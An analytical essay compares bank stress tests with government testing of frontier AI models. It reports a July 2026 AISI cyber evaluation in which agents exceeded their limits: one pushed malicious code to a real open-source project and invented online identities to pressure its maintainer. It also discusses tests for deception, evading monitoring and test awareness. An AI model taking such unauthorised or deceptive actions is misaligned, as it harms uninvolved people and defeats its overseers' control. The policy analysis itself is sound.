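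The newly created European Banking Authority (EBA) ran a tougher test in 2011, with a stricter definition of capital. Eight of 90 banks failed. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that lent mainly to local governments, finished the adverse scenario with a capital ratio of 10.4 per cent, more than twice the pass mark of 5 per cent. The EBA published that result in July. In October the Belgian government bought Dexia's Belgian retail bank, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of the remaining group's borrowing.

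Dexia had funded long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing, as Northern Rock had. When lenders grew nervous about Dexia's holdings of southern European debt, they stopped renewing that borrowing. The test allowed for more expensive funding but not for lenders refusing to provide it, so Dexia's high capital ratio did not show how long the bank could last without new loans. A deeper recession in the scenario would have lowered the ratio somewhat but left the same gap.

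Stress tests can produce useful data even when their verdicts are unreliable. The ECB (2022) describes a consensus among researchers that published stress-test results generally give markets new information. In 2011 the EBA published each bank's government bond holdings by country, so investors who distrusted the official scenario could apply their own loss assumptions.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served American technology companies and their investors, had some $209 billion of assets. It failed on 10 March 2023, the day after customers withdrew about $42 billion. It had never taken the Fed's stress test, although many people asked how it could have passed.

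The Dodd-Frank Act originally applied stress tests to banks with at least $50 billion of assets. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Fed decide how to treat banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Fed chose to test most of them every two years, after a transition period. Its review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure concludes that SVB would have taken its first supervisory test in 2024. The Fed estimates that under the earlier rules SVB would have taken a test every year from 2020, though it might have managed its size and business to stay outside those rules. Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend, was not on the Fed's list of tested banks either, Quartz reported.

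The 2018 law also ended SVB's duty to run its own annual test under that regime. SVB still ran internal tests of whether it had enough cash. When the results were unfavorable, its managers switched to less conservative assumptions, which the Federal Reserve says masked some of the risks.

The Fed's test might not have caught SVB's problem. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The Fed raised its main rate from almost zero in March 2022 to more than 4.5 per cent a year later, but in the severe scenarios of that period, interest rates stayed low or fell. Falling rates raise the value of existing bonds, so the results could have shown gains on the bonds that were SVB's largest weakness.

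The omission followed from the Fed's rules for writing scenarios. Barr explains that the rules require unemployment of at least 10 per cent and a steep fall in house prices, conditions that have historically come with low inflation and falling interest rates. Scenarios since then have kept the pattern, and in both the 2025 and 2026 versions the interest rate on three-month government debt falls to 0.1 per cent.

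The Fed had tested sharp rises in long-term rates in 2014 and 2015, in the milder "adverse" scenarios that it ran alongside the severe ones. It dropped the adverse scenario after the 2018 law. *CCAR 2024*, by the consultancy Capco, lists this among several changes that lightened the regime.

Accounting rules hid the losses too. At the end of 2022 SVB reported a capital ratio of 12.1 per cent, when it needed 7 per cent. The old rules would have made it subtract its losses on bonds it might sell, which would have lowered the ratio to 10.4 per cent, still well above the requirement. Neither set of rules required SVB to subtract its other losses, about $15 billion on bonds it had said it would hold until they matured. Those losses exceeded its entire $13.7 billion of common-equity capital.

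A different rule, in force before 2019, might have helped more by requiring a bank like SVB to hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The Federal Reserve calculates that SVB would have fallen short of this requirement by about $8 billion in December 2022 and $14 billion in February 2023.

In Senate testimony, the economist Paul Kupiec (2023) argued that nobody needed a model to see the danger, because SVB's ordinary regulatory filings showed it was probably insolvent by early March once its assets were valued at market prices. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's internal watchdog, found that examiners should have looked closely at the bank's exposure to rising rates. Kupiec is right that the arithmetic was simple. Supervisors had the figures and did not act on them in time, and they might not have acted on another set of projections in time either.

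### Three ways to miss a failing bank

The tests missed these failures for different reasons, so the remedies differ. Supervisors accepted loss estimates for the Irish banks that were too low, and a harsher scenario and a closer reading of the loan files would have helped. Dexia's test left out the danger that brought the bank down, and a more severe recession scenario would not have added it. SVB was outside the test's scope, and only a change to the law or the Fed's rules could have brought it in.

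The causes can also occur together. If Congress had left the threshold at $50 billion, SVB would have sat the Fed's test and probably passed, because the scenario included no rise in interest rates. Its managers could then have shown depositors an official pass. Testing more firms without covering more risks can therefore make matters worse.

A scenario that is too mild is the easiest of these faults to notice, since anyone can compare it with current forecasts, as critics did in 2009. A missing danger is harder to spot. Northern Rock's plans, for example, included a severe fall in house prices, which would have impressed a reader despite the danger they left out.

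### Several scenarios and exploratory tests

A stress test can cover more dangers if it uses more than one scenario. In December 2022, three months before SVB failed, Barr said in a speech quoted by the blog bankregblog that the Fed was considering whether its test covered a wide enough range of risks. In February 2023 it announced an extra market shock for the largest trading banks, with higher inflation and a milder recession. The banks generally lost less in this shock than in the main one, but their largest exposures were to different trading partners, which a single shock would not have revealed. The extra shock covered trading positions and did not test for the kind of unrealised losses from higher interest rates that led to SVB's failure that March.

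Barr also argues that when a test determines how much capital a bank must hold, the Fed has to keep the main features of the scenario fairly stable from year to year so that banks can plan. Banks then learn what the test penalises, and they may crowd into assets that it treats lightly and spend less on finding risks for themselves. In what the Fed calls an exploratory scenario, which has no effect on capital requirements, officials are free to try an unfamiliar danger or an experimental model, such as one in which depositors flee a bank that reports losses. The Bank of England has used exploratory scenarios since 2017. Barr thinks a fairly small number would cover most of what can go wrong, because large banks have a limited range of businesses.

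The Fed ran a fuller exercise in 2024. Its *Purpose of an Exploratory Analysis* describes two scenarios, one with a severe global recession and the other with a moderate one. In both, banks suddenly had to pay much more for deposits while inflation and interest rates rose. According to the Fed's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications*, the banks' combined capital ratio fell from 12.7 per cent to 10.0 per cent in the severe scenario and to 11.6 per cent in the moderate one. The Federal Reserve (2024) also examined the failure of five large hedge funds, under two sets of market conditions, for the largest and most complex banks.

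These results were reassuring about the large banks as a group. But the Fed published the funding results only as totals, which are a poor way to find another SVB, whose trouble came from being unlike other banks. Higher interest income at 30 lenders can easily hide a shortfall at one other. A bank also has less reason to worry about a bad result that carries no penalty, unless its supervisors follow it up.

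Barr has since gone further and proposed separating the whole stress test from capital requirements. The Fed would raise the fixed requirement to make up the difference, run as many scenarios as it found useful and continue to publish each bank's results. He concedes that a fixed requirement would fit individual banks less closely than the present buffer does, and he would let the Fed require a particular bank to hold extra capital in exceptional cases.

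## Government evaluation of frontier AI compared with a stress test

British and American officials now test some frontier AI models before the public can use them. Their tests involve the same four jobs as a bank stress test, except that the developer has to supply access to the model as well as information, whereas the Fed needs only figures about a bank's business.

### Testing by agreement

Britain set up the AI Security Institute (AISI), originally called the AI Safety Institute, inside the government's technology department in 2023. Developers let it test models before and after release, though no law requires them to. Its staff measure dangerous abilities such as hacking, try to defeat safeguards, and look for signs that a model might deceive people or evade control.

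Developers usually surround a model with filters that block dangerous behaviour. As a trusted testing partner, AISI can turn these filters off to find out what the model can do without them. If a filtered model fails to break into a computer, the tester can't tell whether the model lacked the skill or a filter blocked it. Someone who stole a copy of the model's weights could run the model without the filters.

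The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them and added other companies. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*, CAISI has completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased when CAISI gave the figure.

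Outsiders know little about what most of the forty tests covered or what developers changed because of them. The 2024 agreements did not provide for public reporting, and they left out some frontier developers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

CAISI publishes some results, especially on Chinese models, which it has compared with American ones. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They used ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model is given a software vulnerability and has to develop a complete working attack. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows success rates for Kimi K3 and several other models, with margins of error. This assessment comes closer to the Fed's annual results than any of the government's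 other AI testing, because readers can compare several models on the same tasks.

It is unclear how much more of this CAISI will publish. In June the press reported that the White House had told it to stop publishing its findings. Senator Ted Budd, in his *CAISI Letter* (2026), asked the administration to let the work continue and to publish it where possible. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared four weeks later, so any ban was incomplete.

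### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its testing provisions concern only hacking. They gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of cyber ability and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, consults other officials and then decides which models meet the threshold.

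The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of power grids or hospitals. The order sets no minimum period and counts the days back from this earlier release to partners, although some news reports described it as 30 days before general release. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing of new models.

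According to the Congressional Research Service, a dangerous model could escape review if its developer declined to take part, the agencies defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short. The order also provided no new money.

Critics disagree about how voluntary the scheme is. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, objecting that a developer can decline to hand over a model but can't decline the label, which rests on a benchmark it "can't see or contest". The NSA would struggle to label an unreleased model that it could not examine. But the government can apply pressure in other ways. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public use. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that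 companies now have good reason to treat requests as commands.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more favourable. It argues that any compulsory scheme would have to be built on a government benchmark that can detect a dangerous model, whatever the order says about licensing. That is right, but nobody outside the government can yet check whether the benchmark works.

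### What is known since August

The administration finished the framework by 3 August 2026. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that a White House official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report results. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to AISI because it depends on American companies for most of what it tests.

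One publicly known exclusion is for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The White House told developers about it in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). This is a large gap, because a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Officials can still test such models after release, as CAISI has done with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, but by then they can only warn people about any dangers they find.

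Very little is public about tests under the framework itself. On 27 August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said his agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to the leading developers. He did not say whether any developer had handed over an unreleased model.

A week later OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. The rating means that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI had delayed the release for more safety testing and kept the strongest hacking functions for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Astra is clearly the kind of model the order is about, but the published rating came from OpenAI, which had also written the threshold.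 No public list shows which models, if any, the agencies have tested under the August framework.

### Who does which job

The table sets the government's AI tests beside the Fed's annual bank test.

| Test | Writing the test | Supplying data or access | Running the test | Judging the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual US bank test | The Fed | Banks, by law | The Fed | The Fed, mainly by formula |
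| AISI | AISI | Developers, by agreement | AISI | AISI reports, and the developer decides what to do |
| CAISI agreements | CAISI | Developers, by agreement | CAISI | CAISI reports, and the developer decides what to do |
| June 2026 order | The NSA and other agencies, in secret | Developers, if they choose | The NSA and other agencies | The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered |

Governments have more control over their evaluations of frontier AI than European authorities have over their bank stress test, in which the banks do most of the modelling. But governments depend on developers for access. A large American bank has to report to the Fed, while an AI developer can refuse to take part or agree to less than the tester would like. Defense One notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service or running a copy inside a government system. A tester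 who uses the company's service may be unable to remove the filters or see how the developer trained the model.

The order also has the NSA both set the standard and decide who meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this means no outside expert can catch the agency's mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

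The Fed combines the same two roles, and few people regard that as the main defect of its test. But the Fed publishes its scenario and every bank's result, and a bank can ask it to reconsider, as Morgan Stanley did in 2025. Officials have some reason to keep a hacking benchmark secret, since publishing it might help attackers. If they do, an independent assessor becomes more important, because it has to catch errors that outsiders would otherwise have found.

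Unlike bank supervisors, the NSA also wants to use what it assesses. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the agency has been using versions of Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A presidential directive from June requires national security agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. A bank examiner who relied on the bank for a loan would have to hand the case to someone else. The NSA's interest doesn't necessarily corrupt its judgement, though, and an agency that uses a model every day will learn a lot about it.

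Private auditors are about to join these government testers. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing an audit. Before the financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. An auditor that the developer chooses and pays will face a similar temptation to be lenient, though it could still usefully check whether the company followed its own procedures.

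### Why regulators could be strict in 2009

Kathryn Judge, a law professor at Columbia University, wrote about bank stress tests for Microsoft's project *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*. She describes the same division of work as in the Fed's annual test. She values the tests that banks run for themselves because a supervisor can learn from them how well a bank manages risk. A government that tested AI models itself would have the same reason to keep reading developers' own evaluations.

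Judge mainly argues that stress tests vary with the conditions in which regulators run them. In 2009 regulators could base their scenario on a crisis already under way. They could also be strict, because Congress had given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to rescue any bank that failed the test and could not raise money elsewhere. Without such funds, she argues, regulators hesitate to run a public test that might expose a weak bank and start a panic. The lenient European test of 2010 fits her account. Europe had no common fund for rescuing banks, and its supervisors found only a small shortfall.

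An AI tester is in an easier position in one respect, because a bad result for a model that nobody uses yet won't frighten depositors. The developer can also delay release while engineers work on the problem. But a bad cyber result can still be dangerous to reveal, because attackers may learn from it that widely used software is vulnerable. To deal with this, the order creates a clearinghouse to find such flaws and coordinate repairs, and gives trusted partners early access to the models. These measures give defenders time to prepare and are the order's closest equivalent to the Treasury's $700 billion, but they help only with flaws that somebody can repair before attackers find them.

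Judge writes about the harm that a test result might cause. A test of an AI model can also cause harm while the test is running.

### The British test of July 2026

In July 2026 AISI ran the same cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. The models worked as agents, choosing and carrying out their own steps using software tools. They had access to the live internet, and AISI had turned off safeguards against hacking.

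On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises the source of internet traffic. Within minutes, staff began reviewing the agent's actions. They found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. It had also invented online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, as Out-Law reports. The maintainer spotted the problem and refused the code.

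AISI declared a security incident and stopped all related evaluations. It then reviewed the other runs and found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to the AISI statement quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. Out-Law reports that AISI knows of no real-world harm but had not seen deception this severe before.

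A bank stress test carries no comparable danger, because the Fed can simulate a 58 per cent fall in share prices without anybody selling a share. An agent in a cyber test actually writes code and sends messages, and only the barriers around it keep them from reaching other people. Developers have had the same trouble. Rozen reports that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed just before the August framework that their own AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

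### The case for copying the bank test

The attraction of a stress test for AI is that officials could examine a model under conditions its developer would not have chosen, and do so before anyone got hurt. For that to work as it does in banking, four things need to be true:

- somebody can write the danger down as a scenario
- the results fit a common unit, so that officials can compare models and set a threshold
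- the model in the test is the one that people will later use
- the testers have the skill, time and independence to do the work

Each may hold for one danger and fail for another. A cyber evaluation, which measures how well a model can hack, is a fairly favourable case. A harder case is an evaluation of misaligned behaviour, which tests for conduct that neither the developer nor the user wanted, such as lying about finished work or getting round a restriction.

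### Writing the scenario

A written test suits hacking because people have attacked computers for decades, so testers know what attacks look like and can copy real ones. They can give the model a vulnerable program to attack and check whether the attack works. The task has a clear end, so two testers will usually agree on whether the model succeeded. Such a test can still leave out an important kind of attack, just as the Fed left rising interest rates out of its severe scenarios before Silicon Valley Bank failed.

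To test for misaligned behaviour, the tester has to guess what might cause it. One test might give an agent a deadline it can meet only by cheating, and another might let it find a way to switch off its own monitoring. These tests are useful, but they cover only the situations somebody has thought of. When AISI was testing hacking skill in July, nobody had written a scenario in which the agent would invent people to put pressure on a stranger.

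Barr argues that a few scenarios would cover most of a large bank's risks. This argument depends on banks being in a limited range of businesses, and general-purpose models have no such limit. But testers can turn accidents into new scenarios, as regulators did in 2009 with the market falls of late 2008. A collection of these scenarios would become more useful each year, although it would always overrepresent dangers that have already appeared.

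### Finding a common unit

The Fed can add a bank's losses on credit cards to its losses on office buildings and compare the total with the bank's capital, because all of these are measured in dollars. AI risks have no common unit that would allow the same addition and comparison.

A success rate on ExploitBench lets officials rank models by one kind of hacking skill, if the testers put equal effort into drawing out each model's ability. The rate can't be added to a score for biological knowledge. It also can't go above 100 per cent. In September, less than two months after the Kimi K3 assessment, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model had reached that score. A bank's projected losses can always get worse, but a model twice as good as Astra would get the same score on this test, so testers have to keep writing harder tests.

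Rates of misaligned behaviour are harder to interpret. Agents took unauthorised action in about 8 per cent of the July runs, but that figure gives the same weight to a minor intrusion as to an attempt to plant malicious code. Even if testers had seen no misbehaviour in 122 runs, they could not have confidently ruled out a rate of about 2.4 per cent. If a model has the same chance, *p*, of misbehaving in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour is (1 − *p*)<sup>122</sup>, which is still 5 per cent when *p* is about 2.4 per cent. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 24,000 incidents.

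The tester would need about three million clean runs to rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence. That might be feasible for short tasks that a computer can mark, but it is much less practical for long ones, where people have to read the record to see what the agent did.

### From ability to harm

The two kinds of test differ most in what they predict. A bank stress test starts from known exposures, such as how much each company owes the bank, and projects the losses on them. A capability test shows what a model can do, but it does not predict how much harm will follow, which depends on who uses the model and what defences they meet.

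The damage a model does depends partly on how many attacks criminals attempt with it and how many of those safeguards stop, and a model's test score measures neither. Suppose a hypothetical model succeeds in 40 per cent of attacks in a government test. If criminals try to use it for 1,000 attacks in a year and safeguards stop 95 per cent of them, 50 get through and 20 succeed. At £1 million of damage each, the total is £20 million. If criminals make 10,000 attempts with a model that has the same score, and safeguards stop only 80 per cent, 2,000 get through, 800 succeed, and the damage is £800 million.

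Governments could fill in part of this calculation with data from developers, who know how many people use their models and have records of the requests that their filters block. Regular reports on both would resemble the returns that banks file with the Fed, but the June order has no provision for them. Other parts would remain guesses. A lender can look up how often similar companies defaulted in past recessions, but there are no comparable records of attacks with a new kind of model. Greater ability also does not always mean more damage, because defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws first, which is the purpose of the order's clearinghouse.

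Exposure to misaligned behaviour depends on how many agents are at work and what they are allowed to do. An agent that can only draft emails will do less harm than one that can move money, even if both lie equally often. The developer's customers, who decide what permissions to grant, hold much of this information.

Officials can still set a threshold on ability alone, as the order does. They may reasonably decide that a model able to break into well-protected systems needs stronger safeguards, whatever the expected damage. But they will have to choose that threshold by judgement, because nobody can calculate how much safeguarding a given success rate calls for the way the Fed can calculate how much capital would cover a projected loss.

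### The model in the test and the model in use

Banks also change after a test, since traders can sell their positions the next morning. But most of a bank's loans last for years, and the largest banks are tested every year. AI developers change their models much faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra at the start of September. A developer may also give a model new tools or train it further without changing its name.

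In a cyber evaluation, some differences between the tested model and the public version are deliberate. AISI turns off the filters to find out the most that a model could do, and the public version should be less dangerous than that. But a skilled user with better tools may later get more out of the model than the testers did in a few weeks. Officials should therefore treat a cyber score as the least that the model can do, and test again after any large change.

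An evaluation of misaligned behaviour needs to reproduce the conditions in which the model is used. Filters, instructions and permissions all affect how an agent acts, so removing them changes the behaviour being measured. AISI says that the combination of conditions in its July test does not reflect how the public accesses these models. The 8 per cent rate therefore does not predict what ordinary users will see. Even an exact copy of the released version might behave differently in a test if it recognised that it was being tested.

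### Whether the testers can do the work

The American bank stress test of 2009 took almost three months, even though the banks made the first estimates. The June order gives agencies at most 30 days with a model before its developer sends it to partners. That may be enough for cyber tests, because the NSA has broken into computers for decades and knows of attacks that no developer has seen. It can also prepare its benchmark in advance and run it on each new model. Funding is less certain, since the agencies have to pay for the work from existing budgets.

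No agency has a record of misaligned behaviour comparable to the Fed's loan records. Testers have only a few years of incidents, many involving models that developers have since replaced. They also depend on the developer for much of what they would like to know, such as how it trained the model and what the model did when the company's own staff used it.

Government AI testers are also less independent than the Fed. The Fed's governors serve terms of up to 14 years, and the Fed pays its own costs without asking Congress. CAISI and the NSA answer to the president, and AISI is part of a government department. An administration can press testers to go easy on a model it wants released, or to be harsh on one whose developer it has quarrelled with. If the reported order to CAISI to stop publishing took effect, it did so without a vote in Congress.

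Unlike bank supervisors, testers of agents also have to keep what they are testing contained, while making its surroundings realistic enough for its behaviour to be informative. An agent without internet access can't attack a stranger's project, but the test then shows less about what it would do with that access. AISI's monitoring worked in July to the extent that staff were reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alarm. By then the agent had already sent its code to the project, and the project's maintainer, rather than AISI, kept it out.

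## Whether to publish the test in advance

American agencies keep their hacking benchmark for AI models classified, while the Fed has decided to show banks much more of its stress test before they take it. Seeing the test in advance lets banks point out its mistakes, but it also lets them arrange to pass without becoming any safer.

The Fed's test was always partly public. As Barr points out, the Fed published a description of its models every year and phased in important changes to them over two years. It also announced each scenario in February. But it held back enough detail that a bank could not reliably calculate its own result. Banks wanted that detail and the right to object to it before the Fed used it.

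### How banks exploit a known test

In the late 2010s, some banks bought what they called macro hedges, short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession much like the one in the Fed's scenario. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. According to Barr, the contracts cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. They would have been of little use in a real downturn, because banks would have had to keep renewing them as their price soared. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

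Those banks knew only the general shape of the test. A bank that had the full models could also look for loans whose risk the Fed underestimates and make more of them. Barr compares full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance".

Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, raised a different worry in a 2013 speech, *Stress Testing Banks: What Have We Learned?* He feared that banks that could see the Fed's models would copy them instead of investing in their own, creating a "model monoculture" in which every bank overlooked the same risks. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, uses the same phrase and warns that banks could endanger the whole financial system by crowding into the assets the models treat leniently.

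### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

One American stress test was fully public, and it failed badly. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are companies that Congress created to buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee investors against borrowers' defaults. A 1992 law required their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to set part of their capital requirement with a stress test. OFHEO published the model as a regulation in 2001. Both companies were still passing the test in 2008, when the government had to take control of them. The Treasury eventually gave them more than $187 billion.

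Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found two main faults in OFHEO's stress test. OFHEO never updated the model or its parameters while the rule was in force, although the mortgage market changed a great deal, and the fall in house prices in its scenario was too mild. Each fault made the test seriously underestimate the companies' losses.

Neither fault required Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to exploit what they knew. A secret model that nobody updated would have failed too, so the case is weak evidence about gaming. It is better evidence for what Barr calls ossification, because OFHEO had written its model into a regulation, and changing a regulation takes a long public process. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) asks the public whether the Fed should write its models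 into regulation, which would repeat OFHEO's arrangement.

### When secrecy is worth its cost

Secrecy can also make banks too cautious. Leitner and Williams (2023) analyse this in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, a theoretical paper about a bank deciding whether to make a risky investment. Some such investments are good for society and some are not, and the regulator's model distinguishes them imperfectly. If the bank can see the model, it will make any investment that passes, including bad ones whose risk the model underestimates. If it can't, it may turn down good investments for fear of failing the test.

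The regulator can keep the model secret and reduce that fear by making the test easier, but an easier test lets more bad investments through. Leitner and Williams conclude that revealing part of the model can be the best policy, for example when a shortage of capital would do little harm. By the same reasoning, secrecy is more valuable when a wrong pass would be disastrous.

### The banks' case for disclosure

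The banks' complaint is serious because the test helps set capital requirements worth billions of dollars. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets (RWA), an error of half a percentage point in the projected fall in its capital ratio would make the requirement $2.5 billion too high or too low. A bank that can't see how the Fed reached its figure will struggle to show that the figure is wrong.

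In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Bowman (2025) objects that the test has always had limited transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and no meaningful way to appeal. She regards disclosure as a matter of due process, and said in the accompanying announcement from the Federal Reserve (2025) that capital requirements should not be "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny". Another governor, Christopher Waller, argued in a statement published the same day (Federal Reserve, 2025) that outside comments would help the Fed improve its models. According to the proposal, disclosure would also let banks plan their lending further ahead, because they would know how much capital a new line of business will require.

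Outsiders find mistakes, but they look harder for some kinds than others. Barr expects banks to challenge the parts of a model that raise their requirements and ignore the parts that underestimate their risks. If the Fed corrects only the errors that banks report, he argues, each round of comments will lower requirements a little further. Academics and campaign groups can comment too, but few have a bank's staff or detailed loan data.

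### The lawsuit and the new rules

On 23 December 2024 the Fed announced that it would publish its models and consult on its scenarios, citing recent changes in administrative law. Banking groups sued shortly afterwards. According to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*, they argued that the scenarios should go through notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and considers objections before adopting it. Bowman agreed that the Fed should change the test and complained that it had acted only once a lawsuit was inevitable.

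In April 2025 the Fed proposed averaging each bank's results over two years. In October it published its models and a draft of the 2026 scenarios. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the Fed has proposed a timetable for later years in which it would publish draft scenarios by 15 October, allow at least 30 days for comment and settle the final version by 15 February. It would also consult on any "material" change to a model before using it. A change would be material if it moved one bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average across banks by at least 0.1.

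Publishing the scenario early gives banks time to rearrange their loans and securities. According to *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, Fed governor Lisa Cook acknowledged this danger but thought it smaller in 2026 because the Fed had frozen banks' capital buffers. For later tests, the 2025 proposal would use banks' figures from the end of September, before the draft scenario appears, instead of the end of December. That should stop banks from tailoring those figures to a particular scenario, but they could still exploit models they already know.

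The Federal Reserve (2026) adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026. Campbell reports that the vote was 6–1. The rules largely match the proposals, according to Bao Yilong's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The Fed will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on material model changes. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss. Averaging starts in 2028 so that it uses only results from models the public has had a chance to comment on.

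The Fed expects the changes to cut the year-to-year volatility of capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. Averaging alone could do this. Suppose a bank's capital ratio falls by 3 points in one year's test, 5 in the next and 3 in the third. The part of its buffer that depends on this fall would go from 3 points to 5 and back to 3, but averaging each result with the previous year's would keep it at 4 in both the second and third years.

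More generally, if *d*<sub>t</sub> is the fall in year *t*, the averaged figure changes by (*d*<sub>t</sub> − *d*<sub>t−2</sub>)/2 each year and the unaveraged figure by *d*<sub>t</sub> − *d*<sub>t−1</sub>. If the results vary at random around a steady level, averaging makes the typical change exactly half as large. But it also slows the response to real danger. If a bank takes on more risk and its projected fall rises from 3 points to 5 and stays there, its buffer will not fully reflect this until the following year.

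### Barr's dissent

Bao reports that Barr cast the only vote against the rules and warned that they would significantly weaken both the test and the banks. Barr had explained his reasons in October 2025. The Fed was changing its models as well as publishing them, and he calculated that the new models for loan, market and operational losses (such as fraud) would have raised banks' projected capital ratios in the 2024 and 2025 tests by about one percentage point, or about $115 billion of capital.

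The Fed expected a new revenue model to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new model relied on the banking industry's own estimates of some income and expenses, which banks have reason to make optimistic. The question is still open, because the Fed began another consultation on part of its revenue model when it adopted the final rules. Barr also complained that the Fed had acknowledged that gaming would increase but had not tried to estimate how much capital would be lost as a result. Publishing a model is also hard to reverse, because banks would still know how it works after the Fed withdrew it.

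In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) treats the February 2026 freeze on buffers pending the consultation as an early case of ossification, because it left the buffers at "outdated levels". Bowman's supporters could reply that a first consultation on every model was bound to take time, and that later rounds will cover only changes to the models.

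There is little evidence so far on whether the new process weakens the test. The Federal Reserve made few changes to the 2026 scenarios after the consultation, so comments did not visibly weaken them, although Barr had already thought the draft mild. The mild result of the 2026 test is weak evidence that publication made it easier, since S&P Global (2026) attributes part of the result to recent loan growth. Banks also had less to gain from gaming the test while their buffers were frozen. Results will be more informative once they affect capital requirements.

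Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, thinks the Fed should stop using the test to set capital requirements. Bao reports that he wants supervisors to use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Barr has made a similar proposal, to separate the test from capital requirements. This would have the added advantage, he argues, that the Fed would no longer have a legal reason to publish its models and scenarios for comment.

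A developer has a fairly weak claim to see a test beforehand if the government only wants to learn what an AI model can do. But if a bad result can delay a product or lead to expensive safeguards being required, the developer has much the same claim as a bank to know the standard and challenge mistakes.

### When developers know the questions

A developer that has the questions in an AI test can train its model on them. This can also happen by accident, because developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, which may include published tests and their answers. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) checked for this with more than a thousand new problems written in the style of a popular public test. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems. The leading models of the time did about as well on both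 sets, so a published test does not always give an inflated score, though the researchers needed new problems to find this out.

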